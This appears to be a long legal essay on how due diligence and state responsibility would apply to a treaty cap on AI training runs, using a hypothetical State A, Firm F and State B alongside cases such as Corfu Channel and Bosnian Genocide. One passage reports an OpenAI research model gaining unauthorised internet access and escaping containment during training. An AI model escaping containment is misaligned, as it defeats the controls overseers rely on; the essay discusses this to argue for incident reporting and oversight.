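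The Prevention Articles probably do not cover Firm F's training run, because they apply only where an activity may cause harm through its physical consequences. The Commission included this condition to exclude monetary, socio-economic and similar effects. A coolant leak from Firm F's data centre into a shared river would qualify. A trained model that somebody copies and misuses in State B is much more doubtful, because the training did not physically send anything across the border. For an AI treaty, the Prevention Articles are therefore most useful as a description of careful government that negotiators could borrow.

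Due diligence requires laws that give a regulator the power to act. Under the Commission's commentary on the Prevention Articles, a government should permanently have a legal system and material resources sufficient to carry out its international obligations. A state will struggle to show due diligence if it looks for the power to stop a dangerous activity only after a firm has started it.

In the climate opinion, the Court repeated the point from *Pulp Mills* that diligence requires vigilance in enforcement and control as well as rules. A strict statute would not help State A much if the agency in charge had no inspectors. Argentina's defeat in *Pulp Mills* suggests that a court examines vigilance by looking at what the regulator received, what it checked and what it did about violations.

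The care required of a state still rises with the risk, as the 1872 tribunal held. Under the Commission's commentary, a state must take much greater care in designing policy, and enforce it much more vigorously, when an activity is ultrahazardous. The commentary defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. This matters for AI because people disagree so widely about the probabilities. If State A has accepted a standard of this kind, State B does not have to show that a model the size of Firm F's would probably cause a catastrophe. A small chance of one could be enough to require strict supervision.

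**Capacity.** A poor state with few officials does not have to do everything that a rich one does. In the Commission's 2026 debate, Mario Oyarzábal, an Argentine member, argued that a state's abilities should count, but warned against making the standard completely relative (*Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, 2026). Where a state's own means are too small, Oyarzábal wanted the Commission to consider what international cooperation could supply. Under the Commission's 2001 commentary, a state's economic level is also relevant but does not release the state from its duty. Any government is expected to have some infrastructure and to keep at least a minimum watch over hazardous activities in its territory.

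The standard of diligence changes as people learn more about a danger and find better ways to control it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made this point in 2011, and the climate opinion requires states to take account of scientific and technological information and of relevant international rules and standards. Oyarzábal adds that better technology raises the level of knowledge expected of a state. Under a cap on training runs, if engineers develop a cheap and reliable way to measure the computation done in a data centre, and most parties adopt it, a party that still relies on firms' own declarations will find its position harder to defend each year.

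A court weighs these elements together and, according to the climate opinion, objectively, so State A's belief that its system was adequate does not settle the matter. But the objective test also depends on State A's circumstances, so it does not provide a list of measures that would satisfy every court. This flexibility allows one standard to apply to states as different as Norway and Nauru, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how many inspectors to hire.

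### What "stringent" adds

Under the climate opinion, the standard of diligence for protecting the climate is "stringent". The law of the sea tribunal had used the same word in its own climate opinion of May 2024, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights refers to a heightened or enhanced standard. Ridings thinks that after these opinions one can no longer treat due diligence as "all things to all people", but notes that the first two courts did not explain what a stringent standard requires that an ordinary one does not.

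The word "stringent" may add nothing new. The law of the sea tribunal linked stringency to the high risk of serious and irreversible harm, and the ordinary standard already required more care as the risk rose. "Stringent" would then just describe what that standard requires when the danger is grave. On this reading, using the word doesn't help State B, which still has to show that State A's inspections were too rare or its penalties too small.

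The word "stringent" might instead change how a court reviews the state's choices. Under an ordinary standard, a court could accept any measure within a reasonable range. Under a stringent one, it could ask the state to explain why it did not take an obvious further step, and give less weight to cost or administrative convenience. The Court did not leave the ambition of climate targets entirely to each party, which offers some support for this reading. If State A had inspected Firm F once a year, it might have to justify that interval under a stringent standard, whereas under an ordinary one State B might have to show that no reasonable government would choose it.

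The texts do not settle which reading is right, and the second is more useful to a complaining state. Even so, State B could not simply apply the climate courts' stringent standard to AI. Those courts could rely on decades of government-approved assessments of how serious the danger was, and governments have nothing as settled for frontier AI. State A would argue that the courts adopted their standard because the science was clear. State B would reply that State A conceded the seriousness of the danger when it agreed to the cap. That is a decent reply if the treaty's preamble or negotiating record gives the parties' reasons for wanting a limit, and a weaker one if neither does.

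### A duty, a standard or a rule of responsibility

All this assumes that State A owes somebody due diligence. Whether it does depends partly on what due diligence is, and lawyers disagree about that. UNIDIR counts at least three approaches in current doctrine, which treat it as a principle of international law, a stand-alone obligation, or a standard of conduct attached to a duty of care. Some writers also place due diligence among the secondary rules, which govern responsibility itself, and this creates an additional problem for the Commission.

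The case for a free-standing duty rests mainly on the *Corfu Channel* formula, which is not limited to any subject. Ridings regards this formula as the original form of due diligence and finds that states have revived it when explaining how international law applies in cyberspace. If the case for a free-standing duty is correct, State A must watch over what happens in its territory whether or not the AI treaty mentions supervision, and might have to do so even if it never joined the treaty.

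State practice is mixed. According to UNIDIR, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts committed with information technology, but only as a voluntary norm. Some states argue that a binding rule exists, but others do not accept it, which makes it harder to argue that customary international law already contains a general duty.

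A free-standing duty might also help State B less than it seems to. The formula protects against acts contrary to the *rights* of other states, and Ridings asks which rights those are. If somebody used Firm F's model to sabotage State B's power grid, State B could easily name a right. If the firm has only trained a model that is too large, the obvious right is State B's treaty right to have State A keep to the cap. It is unclear whether a private firm can act "contrary to" a right that exists only against State A. So this duty is better suited to complaints about harmful use than about training.

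Neil McDonald, in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), takes the opposite view, that there is no general obligation of due diligence. Some primary rules require diligence and others do not, so a lawyer has to check whether the particular rule requires it and, if so, how much. A lawyer can infer little about the diligence required to protect a river from the diligence required to protect an embassy. On this view, State B cannot hold State A to a due diligence standard unless a primary rule requires State A to supervise its firms.

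The climate opinion is easier to reconcile with McDonald. In the passage that Ridings quotes, the Court called due diligence "a standard of conduct", and it applied that standard to a duty of prevention it had identified separately. It also found that breaching the standard is an internationally wrongful act, so in practice a "mere" standard can have the same consequences as a duty. Ridings gave a lecture on whether the Court confined due diligence to this role or opened the way to a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

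An article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* proposes that due diligence is a secondary rule. The proposal is attractive because courts use similar language about care and reasonableness in fields that otherwise have little in common, and secondary rules are meant to be the same in every field. It would bring due diligence closer to the Articles, where lawyers would expect to find general rules about responsibility.

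The Articles deliberately contain no general requirement of fault and leave the matter to the primary rules. Ridings asks whether due diligence now brings fault back into the general law "through the back door". Oyarzábal notes that due diligence grew out of the common law's notions of fault and negligence, which the Commission had removed from the secondary rules. Most states that made submissions in the climate proceedings associated due diligence with primary obligations. Making it a secondary rule, and so a general condition of responsibility, could also hurt a claimant, because State A might plead its good efforts even against a treaty that made exceeding the cap a breach regardless of effort.

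Part of the confusion comes from inconsistent terminology. In their submissions on climate change, states often used "due diligence", "the prevention principle" and "the no-harm rule" for the same thing. Oyarzábal suggests separating them into levels. The no-harm rule is the broad foundation, under which a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control. The prevention principle applies this rule to the environment, adding a threshold of significant harm and a duty to assess environmental impact. Due diligence is the standard for judging whether a state has complied.

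Under this scheme, environmental law has a field-specific rule between the general idea and the standard of care, developed through treaties, cases and the Commission's drafts, but international law has no comparable rule for training AI models. Treaty drafters could supply one with a clause obliging each party to take all appropriate measures to keep training runs in its jurisdiction below the cap. State B could then rely on McDonald's view as easily as on the *Corfu Channel* formula.

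### Where the Commission stands

The International Law Commission is now trying to clarify what due diligence requires of states. According to *Due diligence in international law*, its official guide to the project, a working group recommended the topic in 2024. The Commission took it up in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur. The syllabus, which the United Nations published in 2024, lists AI development, space law and global health among the newer fields in which due diligence is relevant.

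The International Law Association, a private learned society, had earlier set up a study group to find out how far different areas of law share an understanding of due diligence. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, asked what the standard entails and whether its versions resemble one another. Oyarzábal told the Commission that the association discontinued the group because it lacked a workable method for comparing due diligence across fields.

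Ridings's introductory first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the material from the late nineteenth century onwards and the Commission's own earlier work, and identifies the questions to examine. According to UNIDIR, the report acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is uncertain and proposes to look for elements common to general international law and the special regimes. Ridings considered it too early to take a firm position on whether due diligence is a primary or a secondary rule, and Oyarzábal agreed.

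The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that Ridings introduced the report on 29 June, members debated it from 30 June to 6 July, and Ridings summed up the debate on 7 July. The bulletin does not mention the Commission sending any draft provisions to the drafting committee, the usual step once a text is ready for detailed work. The Commission adopted the due diligence chapter of its annual report on 28 July and issued the final report in September. The General Assembly had scheduled its debate on the report to begin on 26 October.

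Oyarzábal's main worry about method, which bears directly on AI, is that the Commission may be tempted to use environmental law as a template for everything else because its practice is the most detailed. Some elements of environmental law, such as the threshold of significant harm, may belong only to that field, and carrying them into general law could distort them. Oyarzábal also says that the role of private actors needs closer attention. Human rights bodies increasingly hold that states must regulate companies to prevent violations abroad. Lawyers have not settled whether this is simply a primary duty of the state, or whether a state that fails to regulate could sometimes count as assisting a wrong.

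The Commission's project does not yet have a draft text, so the climate opinion remains a better guide than anything the Commission has produced, though it would need adapting for an AI case. Negotiators who want a clear standard soon would have to write it themselves.

### What a diligent State A would have had in place

Suppose the treaty has a supervision clause that requires each party to take all appropriate measures to keep training runs in its jurisdiction below 10^24 operations. State A is a wealthy country with a large AI industry. Firm F completes a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and State B asks what State A had done beforehand.

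A tribunal would look first at State A's law. By the time the treaty came into force for State A, a diligent government would have made the cap binding on companies, with penalties large enough to matter to a firm that expects to earn billions from a model. It would also have given a regulator power to demand records, enter data centres and halt a run without first winning a lengthy court case. If State A had passed no such law, State B's case would be nearly complete.

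The regulator would also need to know about large runs before they start. Following the Prevention Articles, State A could require a permit for any run approaching the cap, and a new permit for any major change. A firm with a permit for a run of 9 × 10^23 operations would need a new one to go beyond that amount. The application would state the planned amount of computation, where it would take place and what would make the firm stop the run. State A could also require cloud companies to report customers who rent enough chips to exceed the cap, since a firm planning to break the rules may not apply for a permit.

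The timing of these checks matters. If Firm F's cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly what ten thousand of the chips that were standard in 2023 achieve in practice, the whole run takes about 87 days but passes the cap before the end of the third day. A regulator that reads reports every three months would learn of the violation after the run had finished. Monthly reports would let it stop the run before the end, but not before the run passed the cap. To keep the run below the cap, the regulator would need nearly continuous measurement or an automatic stop that the firm could not switch off on its own. Faster chips or a larger cluster would shorten the time available.

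Whether diligence requires continuous measurement depends on the other elements. If the technology exists, costs little compared with the run and is in use elsewhere, State A would struggle to explain why it relied on monthly reports. If the available tools are unreliable or would expose the firm's trade secrets, less frequent inspections might be enough for now. State A's case would then be stronger if it could show that it had looked into the tools and planned to adopt them when they improved.

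A wealthy country like State A, which can host a company that trains frontier models, will have difficulty arguing that it could not afford the engineers to inspect them. A small country where a foreign company has built one very large data centre could make that argument more plausibly. But even that country would have had to decide whether to approve the building. A diligent government could have made inspection by outside experts a condition of the permit, or asked other treaty parties for help.

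Somebody inside State A's government must also be able to decide quickly. Britain had evidence, a statute and lawyers who eventually gave the right advice, but the *Alabama* sailed while the papers were waiting. State A might fail in a similar way if a measurement showed that Firm F had crossed the cap, but the only official who could authorise a halt was on leave. A diligent regulator would have named a deputy, set a deadline for acting on such reports and practised the procedure. A court asking whether State A was vigilant would probably spend more time on these small administrative matters than on the wording of the statute.

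State A could have done all this and still failed to stop Firm F. Suppose Firm F divided the work between two data centres, described the halves as unrelated projects and falsified the measurements at both. Suppose also that the regulator inspected each site, compared its electricity use with the records and found the figures plausible. State A would then have a good defence, provided it acted promptly once it discovered the deception. State B would have to show that a careful regulator would have connected the two projects, for instance because the same engineers appeared on both applications.

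## What a state must know about its firms

If Firm F deceived State A's regulator, State A has a good defense against State B's claim. It has almost none if the regulator had received a report of the run. The case is harder if the regulator never heard of the run because it never asked. Whether State A can then plead ignorance depends on whether the law requires actual knowledge, which is what a state did know, or constructive knowledge, which is what it ought to have known, whether or not it did.

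Only what a state's own organs know counts as the state's knowledge. Several hundred people at Firm F may know exactly how large the run is, but State A does not know until somebody tells an official or an official finds out.

### The minefield off Albania

*Corfu Channel* is the leading case on proving what a state knew. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu through a strait close to the Albanian coast. The British navy had cleared the channel of mines in 1944 and checked it early in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the *Volage* struck another while towing it. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines of a German type in the same channel.

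Britain took Albania to court with three arguments. The first was that Albania had laid the mines itself, but Britain offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy beyond a few launches and motor boats. The second was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships a few days before the explosions. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that so grave a charge needed more certainty than this, and nobody ever established who laid the mines.

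Britain was then in much the same position as State B when it cannot link Firm F to the government. Its remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

The Court held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. The Court accepted, however, that the state may have to give an explanation, and that it cannot simply say it knows nothing. Up to a point, it must say how it used the means it had to find out. Because a foreign government usually cannot investigate inside the state's territory, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

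Some of the circumstantial evidence came from Albania's behaviour. It had watched the strait closely since May 1946, when one of its batteries fired towards two British cruisers, and just before the explosions its look-out posts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British sweep in November, Albania protested to the United Nations about the minesweepers but did not complain that anyone had mined its waters. It did not open an inquiry, although Greece had opened one at once. The Court thought a government might behave this way if it knew about the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

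The rest of the evidence concerned whether the coastguards could have seen or heard the minelaying. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested whether a small motor ship without lights could be detected from the look-out post at St George's Monastery. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The experts concluded that the coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if they were keeping a normal look-out.

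The Court found that Albania had known about the mines. Even if somebody had laid them only the night before, Albania had time to warn the ships, because a look-out post reported the British squadron at about one o'clock and the first explosion came almost two hours later. Albania did nothing, and the Court held it responsible by eleven votes to five.

The Court set the amount in December, in its *Judgment of 15 XII 49 (Corfu-Compensation)* (1949). Albania, which did not attend the hearing, had to pay £843,947. This included £700,087 for the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for the *Volage* and £50,048 for the dead and injured. The last figure is small because Britain had claimed only its own costs, such as pensions. According to Hansard (1950), the record of Britain's parliamentary debates, a minister told the House of Commons that the Court had awarded the full amount claimed and that the government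 would soon discuss payment with Albania. The two governments did not settle until 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court found that Albania knew about the minefield, though lawyers often cite the case for what a state ought to have known. Much of the proof was Albania's own vigilance. If Albania had posted no look-outs, its knowledge would have been much harder to prove. A rule that held states responsible only for what they actually knew would therefore reward governments for not looking.

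Later law partly closes this gap. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, the Court held that the duty to prevent genocide arises once a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. The second test is constructive knowledge, though the Court was interpreting a single treaty about a very grave crime. Oyarzábal links the "ought to have known" standard to the vigilance expected of good government in identifying risks, and wants the International Law Commission to analyse it more thoroughly.

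### Whether a state has to look

If a state answers for what it ought to have known, it matters whether it must also actively look for breaches. Governments have argued about this mostly over hacking, because attackers can route an operation through computers in a country without its government knowing.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, takes a middle position. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a research centre in Estonia that works with NATO. They thought a state could be in breach if it did not know of a harmful operation from its territory but objectively should have known. But they rejected a general duty to take preventive measures, including a duty to monitor networks, because no state can defend against every possible threat. On this view, a state is answerable for operations it would have noticed in the normal course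 of events, but it does not have to set up a system to detect others.

Governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a binding duty. *Due diligence*, a page in CCDCOE's online guide to cyber law, treats the duty as existing law and lists Australia, the Czech Republic and Estonia among the states that agree. France, Germany and Japan also agree. The guide lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada as states that describe due diligence as a voluntary norm.

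Estonia supports a binding duty mainly because, without one, injured states would be defenceless against attacks from other states' territory. The United Kingdom replies that states themselves have called the norm non-binding, which suggests that it is not yet law. Israel warns against borrowing from environmental law, since computer networks are decentralised and largely private. New Zealand is not convinced that a binding rule exists. It says that any such rule should apply only to what a state actually knows, and should not require states to monitor everything on their networks.

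A United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a compromise in 2021. According to UNIDIR, the voluntary norm applies when a state is aware of a wrongful act coming from its territory or "has been notified in good faith" of one. The state should then take feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the act, but the norm does not require the state to monitor all activity. Without such monitoring, detection could start with a tip, usually from the victim.

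Negotiations open to all UN members, held from 2021 to 2025, got no further. Their final document merely notes "diverse views" on due diligence, according to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter on the legal debate in UNIDIR's 2026 survey of the talks. The chapter also describes a broader split, in which many states thought existing law was sufficient while others, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, wanted a new binding treaty to fill what they saw as gaps. *Due diligence in cyberspace* (2026), UNIDIR's announcement of an event it held for the Commission in July, notes that states still interpret the required level of knowledge differently.

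Contrary to the *Tallinn Manual*, Okwori (2026) argues in *The Obligation Within the Obligation* that states have a duty to monitor networks and infrastructure, and that monitoring is the most important step in fulfilling their duty to prevent cyber harm. Private groups carry out more and more attacks, and a state that never monitors will rarely be able to stop one. A duty to monitor is the best answer to the incentive problem in *Corfu Channel*, because a state could not then improve its legal position by remaining ignorant.

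The main objection to a duty of general network monitoring is that it could encourage surveillance. Malicious traffic looks much like ordinary traffic, so a government that had to find it would have a reason, and perhaps an excuse, to inspect everybody's communications. Governments that already spy on their citizens could call the practice an international obligation. The duty would also burden states with few engineers, which might be in permanent breach. Okwori acknowledges the privacy and state capacity issues but defers discussing them. Both objections seem serious enough to explain why so few governments have accepted the duty.

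Both objections are weaker for large training runs. To check a cap, a regulator needs to know who is using how many chips, where and for how long. It does not have to read anyone's messages, though it would have to protect trade secrets and the identities of cloud customers. Companies already keep these figures for billing and planning, so they could do most of the work of collecting them.

The burden would still be larger than Firm F's case suggests. Firm F used about ten thousand chips, but a thousand of the same chips would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about 29 days, and a hundred in about 290. A rule that covered only the largest data centres would catch Firm F but miss a much smaller company that trained for a month. With a cap this low, State A would need reports from many operators, so negotiators who want light reporting have a reason to set the cap higher.

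### If State A never asked

Suppose State A does not require firms to report training runs, and its officials first learn of Firm F's run from State B's complaint. State B would want to show, as Britain did, that State A must have known anyway.

The visibility test that helped Britain would not help State B much. Ten thousand chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 15 megawatts, which a grid operator would almost certainly notice. But a data centre that answers customers' questions all day may draw just as much, so the power use is evidence of computing but not of its purpose. State B would do better with documents, such as a subsidy application that gave the size of the planned run or the minutes of a meeting at which Firm F briefed a minister. State A's reaction to the complaint might be evidence too. If it protested about foreign spying and opened no inquiry, a court might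 treat that as a sign that it knew about the run, as the court in Britain's case treated Albania's telegrams.

State B also has to be careful how it collects evidence. Britain said it swept the channel in November 1946 partly to secure the mines as proof. The Court used what the sweep had found, but held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. If State B's agents broke into Firm F's data centre, State A would have a similar complaint. It is less clear that a remote intrusion would violate State A's sovereignty, because, as Gronke and Steinbrecher record, states disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can breach by itself.

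If State B cannot prove actual knowledge, the result depends on the treaty. If the treaty only sets a cap, State B may have to rely on the general duty not to *knowingly* allow harmful use of territory, assuming that duty covers a training run. New Zealand's approach would then excuse State A. The *Tallinn Manual*'s approach might excuse it too, since without a reporting rule State A would have received no information in the normal course of events. State B would have to argue that a government that has accepted a cap and hosts a company able to exceed it should have arranged to find out. This argument is reasonable, because State A could foresee the problem when it joined the treaty. But existing authorities do not clearly support it, and State A could cite the many governments that have refused a duty to monitor.

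State A's ignorance would count against it under a clause that requires all appropriate measures to keep runs below the cap. *Pulp Mills* treated monitoring private operators as part of diligence, and a state cannot enforce a limit on operations without some way to count them. State B would not have to show that any official knew of Firm F's run, because the missing rule would itself be a failure of diligence. State A might still have an excuse if the treaty had only just come into force, or if State A had a different system that would normally have revealed the run.

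State B can also end State A's ignorance by warning it. If State B noticed the run on day 40 and sent a letter with credible details, State A would still have 47 days to stop the run and could no longer say it had no reason to look. The letter would come too late to keep the run below the cap, and State B may not want to reveal how it found out. A treaty that relied on such warnings would therefore work best for states with good intelligence services.

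### What only the firm can see

A very large training run needs buildings, chips and power, which an outsider could observe. Other things that a treaty might regulate leave no observable trace, as in an episode at OpenAI, the American AI company.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is dated 18 November. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

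Nobody outside the company could have detected this episode by watching the site from the road or reading its electricity meter. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described it on 27 September, a week after it happened and four days before the pause ended, based on the company's incident report. An official who relied on the news would have had little time to ask questions before training resumed. Federal law also did little to guarantee an earlier warning. A month before, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that the US government's review of frontier models was voluntary and that its details were not public.

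OpenAI was fairly open by the standards of private companies. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that by 16 September the company had disclosed six other incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. On 21 September, the day after the model gained access, OpenAI called for common incident reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. A company that expected to lose its licence or a large contract might have kept quiet.

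Suppose a treaty required each party to ensure that its firms contained their models during training. If State A had no incident reporting law, it could truthfully say it knew nothing about a failure inside Firm F, and State B would have no way to contradict it. *Corfu Channel* would help State B little, because State A could not have seen the failure by watching its coastline. State A's constructive knowledge would depend almost entirely on what it should have required Firm F to tell it. A careful government would set a short deadline for reporting serious incidents, make firms keep their logs, and protect employees who contact the regulator. It would probably also punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, since otherwise firms would have a reason to say nothing.

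Outside experts working inside the company would help, but only if they could talk to the government. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards under agreements that include rules on publication and disclosure. Such assessors' knowledge is private, like that of the company's own engineers. If State A's law appointed similar assessors at Firm F and gave them public powers of inspection, State B could argue that State A knew whatever they knew.

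Requiring reports also makes it harder for a government to claim ignorance. If Firm F's report reaches the regulator and nobody opens it for three weeks, State A will struggle to claim that it did not know what the report said. A government that requires reports therefore needs enough staff to read them, and one that worries about being held responsible may choose not to require them.

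## Duties of effort, duties of result and the moment of breach

If State A promised only to try to stop large training runs, a tribunal has to ask what the state knew about Firm F and what it did. The tribunal can skip those questions if State A promised that no such run would take place, and ask only whether one did.

Under Article 12 of the Articles, a state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not match what the obligation requires. The International Law Commission says that whether and when this happens depends on the obligation's "precise terms". Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make proper efforts towards an outcome, from an obligation of result, which requires it to bring the outcome about.

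Two human rights cases illustrate the distinction. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights held that Austria had to take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully, but could not guarantee that they would. This was an obligation of conduct. Three years earlier, in *Colozza*, the same court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result. Italy had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial he had not been told about, and had not let him contest the conviction afterwards. Yet even in *Colozza* the judges looked at both the missed trial and what more Italy could have done. The Commission concludes that the distinction can help establish when a breach occurred, but has no specific consequences under the Articles. State B therefore has to base its argument on the treaty's wording.

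### Four ways to word the duty

A treaty could deal with private training runs in at least four ways:

- Each party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent runs above the cap in its jurisdiction (a duty to try).
- Each party shall ensure that firms in its jurisdiction do not exceed the cap (a duty to ensure).
- Each party shall prohibit runs above the cap by law and enforce the prohibition (a duty to enact and enforce).
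- Each party guarantees that no run above the cap takes place in its jurisdiction (a guarantee).

The duty to try is an obligation of conduct, so State A can defend itself by showing that it regulated Firm F properly. The guarantee is an obligation of result, so good regulation is no defence. State A might still plead one of the general excuses in the Articles, such as force majeure, but force majeure requires an event that made compliance materially impossible. A firm's deception of its regulator would probably not qualify.

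"Ensure" is the hardest of these words to interpret. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber read it as a duty to make the best possible efforts, although in everyday English it sounds like a guarantee. Ridings treats what kind of treaty language creates a due diligence obligation as an open question, and asks whether the answer depends on context.

The International Court of Justice used both wordings in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. In 1993, during the war, it ordered the government in Belgrade to "take all measures within its power to prevent" genocide and to ensure that armed units and other groups under its control, direction or influence did not commit it. In its 2007 judgment, the court found in a single paragraph that Belgrade had disobeyed both instructions, because it had done nothing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. A government that does nothing fails either test, so the case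 doesn't establish whether "ensure" demands more than "take all measures". Negotiators who want a treaty to guarantee a result should therefore not rely on the word "ensure".

### Duties to pass a law

A duty to enact and enforce a law combines an obligation of result with an obligation of conduct. State A must have passed the law by a given date, and trying to get a bill through parliament is not enough. Enforcement usually requires only proper efforts, since no police force catches every offender. Oyarzábal thinks the contrast between conduct and result largely disappears when a rule specifies the conduct it requires, because performing that conduct then becomes the result.

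Two arms control treaties word this duty very differently. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids to states. It expressly requires criminal legislation, which must also cover the party's nationals abroad, and bars each party from permitting forbidden activities in any place under its control. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is much looser. It requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of the banned weapons within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. It does not mention legislation or penalties, although a government can hardly prohibit private conduct without a law. A party could therefore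 argue that a brief administrative ban with small fines was enough, an argument the chemical convention rules out.

A state can break a duty to legislate before any firm misbehaves. The Commission notes that a state breaches some obligations merely by passing an incompatible law, and others only when its officials apply that law. It also treats keeping an incompatible law in force as a continuing wrongful act. The same reasoning should apply when a state fails to pass a required law. If the treaty gives State A until the end of the year to ban runs above the cap, State A is in breach from 1 January until it passes the ban, even if Firm F has not yet bought any chips. Neither of the weapons conventions sets a date in these articles, and both let parties act in accordance with their constitutional processes. A slow government can therefore argue that its parliament is still considering the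 matter, which it could not do if there were a deadline.

Besides the duty to prevent genocide in Article I, the Genocide Convention contains a separate duty in Article V to enact the necessary legislation. The Gambia relied on both against Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, and in 2022 the International Court of Justice confirmed that it could do so. The Court gave its final judgment on 19 November 2026 and, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026), ruled that Myanmar had violated the convention. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has separate headings for the duties to prevent, punish and legislate. State B could likewise complain about a missing law and a completed run as separate breaches.

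### When a failure to prevent becomes a breach

Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The breach lasts as long as the event continues and the state remains bound by the duty. In the *Trail Smelter* case, for example, the breach lasted as long as the smelter's fumes continued to cross the border.

Firm F's run passes the cap on day 3. If State A has breached a duty to prevent such runs, the breach begins that day and continues until the run ends on about day 87. State A could shorten the breach by stopping the run on day 40, but could not undo it. The model still exists after day 87, but the Commission distinguishes a continuing breach from a completed breach with lasting effects. To argue that State A was still in breach a year later, State B would need another clause, such as a ban on keeping or using models trained above the cap.

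Preparing to break a treaty is not normally a breach. In the early 1990s Czechoslovakia built works on its own territory that would let it divert the Danube without Hungary's agreement. The International Court of Justice held that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia dammed the river in October 1992, since until then it could have abandoned the scheme. Similarly, building a data centre capable of a run above the cap would not normally breach the cap. The Commission accepts that preparations may be a breach if they predetermine the final decision, but says that no formula can identify such preparations in advance.

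In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court applied Article 14(3) to the duty to try to prevent genocide. That duty begins before any genocide does, once the state knows or should know of the risk, and the Court thought any other reading absurd. But the state is responsible for having done nothing only if genocide or another punishable act under the convention follows. *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva* (2007) describes prevention as an enduring duty of vigilance and cooperation for every party. Under the Court's rule, a state can neglect that duty for years without committing a wrongful act, as long as no punishable act follows.

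### The capacity to influence

The massacre took place in Bosnia, so the Court could not base Serbia's duty on control of the territory. It held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, and that these depend first on its capacity "to influence effectively" the people likely to commit genocide. This capacity varies with the state's distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links with those people, and what international law permits it to do.

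Belgrade had closer political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the convention. It also had warnings of the danger at Srebrenica. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, went to Belgrade and pressed President Slobodan Milošević to arrange access to the people there. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević had told him he warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying this. The Court concluded that the danger must have been clear, and that Belgrade's claim to have been powerless was hard to reconcile with its known influence.

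The Court found Serbia in breach because it had means available to try to prevent the massacre and manifestly did not use them. It did not require proof that Serbia could have stopped the massacre, since such proof is difficult and several states acting together might have succeeded even if one alone would have failed. By the same reasoning, if State A had never inspected anything, it could not escape responsibility by showing that Firm F would have deceived the inspectors anyway.

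Bosnia had also accused Serbia of complicity, or helping the killers. That claim failed because the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica was made only shortly before the killings, and nobody proved that Serbia knew of it when it supplied its aid. Complicity required active help and full knowledge of the killers' intent, whereas the duty to prevent required neither. State B would have the same reason to claim failure to prevent rather than complicity if State A had subsidised Firm F without knowing how large a run it planned.

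The Court said that duties to prevent vary from treaty to treaty and that it was not laying down a general rule. Its test would still be easy to apply to State A, which can order Firm F to stop and can cut off its electricity. The test might also apply to other countries. Suppose a company in State C made Firm F's chips and could refuse to service them. If the AI treaty's duty to prevent did not mention territory, State B could argue that State C should have used this influence. State C could not lawfully send agents to sabotage the data centre, but it could restrict exports. However, influence is a vaguer measure than jurisdiction, and a government would struggle to know in advance how much influence would create a duty.

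The strictness of the test is also somewhat uncertain. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, observes that courts usually work out what such duties require case by case, but that the Court avoided this by holding that only manifest breaches count. State A might then avoid responsibility with weak regulation, as long as it had some. The "stringent" standard of the climate opinion would suit State B better.

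### If the event is a catastrophe

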